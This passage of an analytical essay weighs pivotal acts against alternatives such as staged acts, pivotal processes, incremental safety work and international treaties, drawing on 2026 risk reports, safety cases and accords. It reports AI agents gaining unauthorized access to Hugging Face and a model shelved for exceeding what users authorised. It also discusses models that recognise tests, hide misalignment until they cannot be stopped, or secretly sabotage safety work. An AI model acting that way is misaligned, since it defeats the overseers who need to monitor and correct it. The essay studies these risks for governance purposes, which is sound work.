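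Both ratings refer to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the claims behind them. Among them are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It thinks each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

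Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if no single mistake would undermine them all. But if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, both its current tests and its experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

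The rating would not carry over to an AI built for a pivotal act. Such an AI would probably have strong covert abilities, so Anthropic could no longer claim that its models lack them. The remaining evidence would have to support more trust in a much more powerful system.

Outside checks of the rating have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. When Anthropic released the more capable Mythos 5.2 later in the year,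 thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its misalignment risk was still low. But he complained that such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes", because the company collects a great deal of data and then makes a judgment that the data do not determine.

A more formal approach is to use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an AI learns from rewards for what it does. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they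 would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability.

Parts of the proposal address the danger of a flawed safety case. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague who did not write the case must write a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the claims. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also set limits beyond which training cannot continue and track whether models recognize tests. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of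 the finished model.

The veto makes a wrongful run less likely, unless the reviewers, who all work for the same company and read the same evidence, make the same mistake.

In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because internal tests showed that it did not reliably keep to what its users had authorized. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. People can detect and recover from this kind of failure. But the operators of a pivotal act would badly need an AI that keeps to its instructions, since one that exceeded them during the act might be impossible to call back.

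OpenAI wrote in the same post that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while developing a model, so it relies heavily on sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Monitoring and restrictions like these let a developer work safely with an AI whose alignment is in doubt. A pivotal act removes much of that protection, because the AI has to affect the world on a large scale and may have to act faster than people can follow.

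Anthropic has postponed work for similar reasons. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, partly to raise its alignment standards first, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. Dario Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident.

By December, OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the test for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable. To measure capability, the company favors combining a score for how well a model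 predicts text with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

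## Acts designed to be less irreversible

Developers who cannot gather enough evidence for an ordinary pivotal act could look for an act that requires less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the best alternative is worth 0.6, that a recoverable failure loses 0.01, and that an unrecoverable failure destroys everything. If people could stop a misaligned AI nine times out of ten, the average loss from failure would fall from 0.6 to 0.069, and the confidence required by the break-even formula would fall from 60 to about 15 percent.

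But a safer act may achieve less. If success were worth 0.7 instead of 1, because the act bought some time without ending the danger, the required confidence would rise to 41 percent. If success were worth 0.65, it would rise to 58 percent, and nearly all of the advantage would be gone. To judge a safer act, people therefore need to know what could be undone, who could undo it, whether the act would still stop other developers, and how capable the AI would have to be.

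### Buying time with a limited task

Uploading researchers attacks nobody, and one commenter in an online discussion of pivotal acts preferred it to burning GPUs for that reason. The uploaded researchers would solve alignment and build a fully aligned AI, which might then persuade the rest of the world to step back from danger without deceiving or coercing anyone. Rivals would have less reason to retaliate against this plan than against an attack on their data centers.

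The operators could pause the researchers' computer, but they could not take back what other people had learned from the brain scans. Other developers could continue their work, so the plan would succeed only if the researchers finished first. At 10,000 times normal speed, a six-month lead would give them 5,000 years. Experiments in the outside world are more likely to limit their progress, since they would experience a one-day test as a 27-year wait. The copies would also have to be accurate, and the researchers would have to stay sane and honest for a very long time. With thousands of years to prepare, the fifty researchers might also be able to seize power themselves.

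The act does much less to make it possible to recover from a misaligned AI. In Arbital's version, the AI does not model human minds in detail, but it builds molecular machines. A misaligned AI could misuse them before anyone had scanned a brain. The lower threshold may therefore be about as high as for burning GPUs.

Even an act that stops every rival may not provide enough time. A forum writer imagined an AI that permanently halts all other AI projects and ensures that developers always succeed in giving an AI the goal they intend. Pressures unrelated to rivals still force people to launch a powerful successor quickly, and they have to choose its goal. One proposed goal has an unnoticed flaw that would cause humanity to die out over a few dozen generations. The writer assumes this pressure without showing that it is likely, but a political struggle over the AI could plausibly create it.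 A plan to gain time should therefore include a way to stop the people who control the AI from cutting that time short.

### Acting in stages

Developers could also divide a pivotal act into stages and check the AI after each one. Alaga and Schuett propose something similar for ordinary AI development in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work until it had adequate precautions, and other developers would pause too.

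Suppose that people could still stop the AI during the first three stages of an act, and that a misaligned AI had a 30 percent chance of revealing its misalignment in each. The operators would then catch a misaligned AI about 66 percent of the time. If the alternative to the act is worth 0.6 and stopping early reduces that value by 0.01, they could reasonably begin with 35 percent confidence that the AI is aligned, instead of 60 percent. After three stages without a problem, their confidence would have risen to about 61 percent.

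The operators would still need 60 percent confidence to go past the last point at which they could stop, and the stages only give them a chance to reach it. If a misaligned AI would behave perfectly until nobody could stop it, the operators would learn nothing from three good stages and would need 60 percent confidence from the beginning.

Rivals can also observe the stages of a pivotal act. If the first stage disabled a few data centers, it would warn the owners of all the others, and the people running the AI could not pause for long without inviting retaliation. Stages work better when the early ones harm nobody, as when an AI does research before it controls equipment. The AI must still be as capable as the undivided act would require, because it has to complete the last stage.

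### Critch's case against planning a forcible act

Critch objects to planning a pivotal act as well as to carrying it out. He considers a laboratory that intends to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. The laboratory might hack into competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, turn the public against them with automated media campaigns, or threaten them until they give in.

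He expects such a plan to do harm years before anyone could carry it out. The laboratory would have to hire people who could at least tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the staff grew, they would find it harder to keep up a feeling of "us against the world" and would start to distrust one another. If they got the power they wanted, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defense, and it would be hard to stop them from doing something rash.

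Employees who left for other companies would also spread news that the laboratory was willing to invade its competitors' property, and staff at those companies might fear for their physical safety. The companies would also have more reason to race and take risks, because the winner would decide everyone else's future. The laboratory's chief executive would have cause to worry too, because an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with a thumb drive and use the AI against the laboratory. If Critch is right, planning a pivotal act increases the hazard of waiting, which seems to justify acting with less confidence.

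Critch accepts much of the usual case for a pivotal act, including that one safe AGI would not stop someone else from building an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore attack the others. Before it has AGI, the group will probably develop other surprising capabilities, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the developers do not have to do everything themselves at the last minute.

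He does think humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons. These could stop an AI that had escaped onto the internet or a country building AGI recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building them.

In what Critch calls a pivotal process, many institutions together bring about a change that one institution would make alone in a pivotal act. Several countries and companies might separately design devices for this purpose, build them, and install them in different places. Each could remove its own devices if it had made a mistake, and no single AI or laboratory would control the whole system. Because people would do much of the work, the AI wouldn't need to be as capable. Critch argues that trying to cooperate is safer and more practical than leaving everything to one institution, but he doesn't predict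 that the attempt will succeed.

One commenter replied that an action unlikely to cause a disaster can still be likely to precede one. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. The commenter expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless some act or process prevented this, and expected careful developers to be slower than careless ones. Additional steps could then use up the little time the careful developers had. The commenter would accept a process if it was the most promising option, but objected to ruling out single acts in advance.

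Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited technical ability would make cooperation unnecessary and unlimited political power would make advanced AI unnecessary, but any realistic plan needs some of both. For example, if governments will inspect data centers and close dangerous ones, an AI does not have to. Political cooperation can therefore reduce the lower threshold, and it may widen the window more easily than alignment research can.

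### Many small improvements

Carlsmith goes further and doubts that people should think in terms of single decisive acts. His alternative is a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many modest contributions together make the world safe.

He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI, which helps them even more. In the other, people use AI they can trust to improve safety, which allows them to use more capable AI safely. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or help to restrain it. AI systems might, for example, watch for other AIs that have escaped human control, prove that important software is secure, speed up vaccine development, or design chips that let countries verify what others are doing with them.

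People could withdraw most of these measures one at a time, and nobody would need power over all of them. Most would not stop other developers, but they would make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over. Unlike a ban on AI, they might also last without anyone to enforce them, since a repaired program, for example, stays repaired.

The effects of misalignment would also be less abrupt. Suppose each of a hundred improvements removes 2 percent of the remaining danger. Together they remove about 87 percent. If misaligned AIs secretly make a quarter of them useless, the rest still remove about 78 percent. A single pivotal act, by contrast, could be ruined completely by one misaligned AI. This comparison assumes the sabotage only wastes work. If an AI hid a flaw in security software that everyone then installed, one bad improvement could outweigh many good ones.

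Defenses that work against AI systems of roughly human ability may fail against a superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts that people will need as much time as possible if alignment is hard, and that restraining AI development is extremely important even if AI can do alignment research. But he is skeptical of strategies that depend only on restraint, because he thinks a long worldwide pause would be hard to achieve. He also thinks that giving up on using AI for safety now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, though he grants that it is also the most dangerous.

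### International agreement

As Carlsmith understands them, MIRI's leaders believe AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for this work until people make radical progress on alignment. They also think people may have to enhance their own abilities first, which would require a long pause. Similarly, the commenter who had preferred uploading researchers no longer thought alignment was tractable enough for a pivotal act, and wanted to halt AI development and work on human enhancement instead.

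MIRI's recent proposals are consistent with this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its technical governance team, describes a possible treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research until people could build superintelligence safely (later published in conference proceedings under the same title as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). In MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), the first of fifteen articles prohibits the parties from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction work toward it. The parties would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, though they would not have to enforce it themselves. These measures could include sanctions and, if nothing else worked, narrowly targeted cyber or military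 attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

Such an agreement would not be a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, because no powerful AI would carry it out. Governments would have to be confident that others were complying, rather than that an AI was aligned. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, partly because harmless and dangerous AI can be hard to tell apart. Scher and colleagues think their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, though they say the political will does not yet exist. They add that advances in AI could make the measures less effective. For instance, if developers learned to build powerful AI with far fewer chips, inspectors who looked only for large data centers would miss it.

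Some critics object that countries outside the agreement would take the lead. Supporters answer that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere.

Negotiations might also take too long. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Yudkowsky has estimated that within two years of the first developer having an AI that could destroy the world, five others would have one too. If both figures are roughly right, governments would have to start negotiating years before anyone had such an AI, or negotiate much faster.

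Governments could amend or end most of the agreement if it proved to be a mistake. In an online discussion, some readers complained that MIRI's treaty had no exit plan. A supporter replied that its international governing body could relax the rules once developers had credible safety cases, and that it was better to leave the details to people who would know more by then. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A fixed date makes the end of a ban easier to plan, but alignment research may not be finished by then.

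Military attacks would be the least reversible part of the agreement. If a country with nuclear weapons refused to close a facility, bombing it might start a war. A pivotal act carries the same danger, but under the agreement governments would make the decision and would not need to trust an AI.

A pivotal act has to be better than the best alternative, so the standard for it also rises as an agreement becomes more likely. Anyone deciding how much confidence to require therefore has to judge how likely governments and companies are to cooperate.

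### What governments and companies agreed to in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested Critch's expectation that demonstrations of danger would prompt outsiders to help. In July, many of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), this and other breaches led some federal agencies to increase pressure, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies.

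Also in July, employees of leading AI laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and they wanted countries to coordinate in building them. The letter did not commit any company to slow down. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agreed that people should prepare in advance, because otherwise they might be unable to coordinate or might have to use much worse methods. OpenAI agreed that the world may need to pace AI development at some point.

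On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace frontier development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development. The endorsements did not oblige any company to slow down.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the industry's proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. It identifies competition, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Competition law may be another. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that the authorities might treat rival companies that agreed to slow down as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

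Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. The companies agreed to monitor their models, assign internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It does not limit how capable a model may become, and it does not apply to companies that did not sign.

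The accord became more specific on December 3, when its signatories agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders will therefore soon be able to see whether the companies keep these promises, though nobody can force them to.

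The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Before the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

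After the meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's state news agency, which reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. If both governments kept to Bessent's version, neither could let an AI carry out a forcible pivotal act on its own, but both could keep developing more capable AI. The two countries were also still competing. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China objected.

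Amodei made the most specific proposals in a second essay, published on November 30. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models and to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. UA.News adds that regulators could lengthen the wait and that there would be limited exceptions for safety work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but did not explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

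Anthropic has already delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, though its smaller research projects continue. Suppose, on the invented scale used earlier, that safety work raises the upper threshold by one unit a year. A six-week delay would then raise it by about 0.1 units, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about 0.2. Repeated waits could add up, provided competitors had to wait too.

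Critch was therefore right that visible dangers could bring in outsiders, who began to help within months. But by early December, none of these efforts had produced an enforceable limit on how capable an AI may become. The audits and incident channel are a reasonable start for someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years, but there is much less reason to rely on them if one expects it in two.

### Which proposals can last and still allow correction

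The proposals differ most in who could reverse them after a mistake.

| Proposal | What people could undo | Who could undo it | Would it stop other developers? | AI capability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded researchers | The computer's operation, but not the spread of knowledge | The operators, if they react quickly | Only if the researchers finish first | Very high |
| Act in stages | The early stages | The operators, until the AI can resist | Perhaps not until the last stage | Same as the undivided act |
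| Pivotal process | Each institution's own part | The institutions | Yes, if enough take part | Lower |
| Many small improvements | Most individual measures | Whoever adopted them | Mostly not, but they limit the damage | Moderate |
| International agreement | Most rules, but not military attacks | Member governments | Yes, if verification and enforcement work | None |

Uploading researchers or acting in stages still leaves a conflict between making an act last and being able to correct it. Once the AI is strong enough to complete the task, people can correct a mistake only if the AI lets them. Pivotal processes and international agreements leave people able to make corrections, but those people may disagree or give up too early.

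A voting rule can make a ban on advanced AI hard to end by mistake but fairly easy to end for a good reason. Suppose that ten governments maintain the ban, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly wanting to end it. If any one of them could end it for everybody, the ban would have a 40 percent chance of ending by mistake each year. If six had to agree, the chance would be about 3 in a million. Now suppose that the ban should end, and that each government has a 70 percent chance of recognizing this. At least six would do so about 85 percent of the time. The rule would work less well in both cases if the governments shared the same mistaken information.

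The vote decides only whether the ban continues officially. A government that lost the vote could still build an AI in secret, so the others would need to be able to detect and stop it. Many small improvements, such as secure software and good vaccines, avoid part of this problem because they remain useful even if some don't cooperate. They might be enough if they could contain whatever AI a defector built, but a superintelligence would probably require enforcement as well.

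If people found verification too difficult, governments might be tempted to let a powerful AI enforce the ban. They could use AI to design monitoring equipment, have human experts check the equipment, and still be able to switch it off. But if they let an AI find and destroy forbidden data centers by itself, they would need as much confidence in its alignment as the operators of a pivotal act would.
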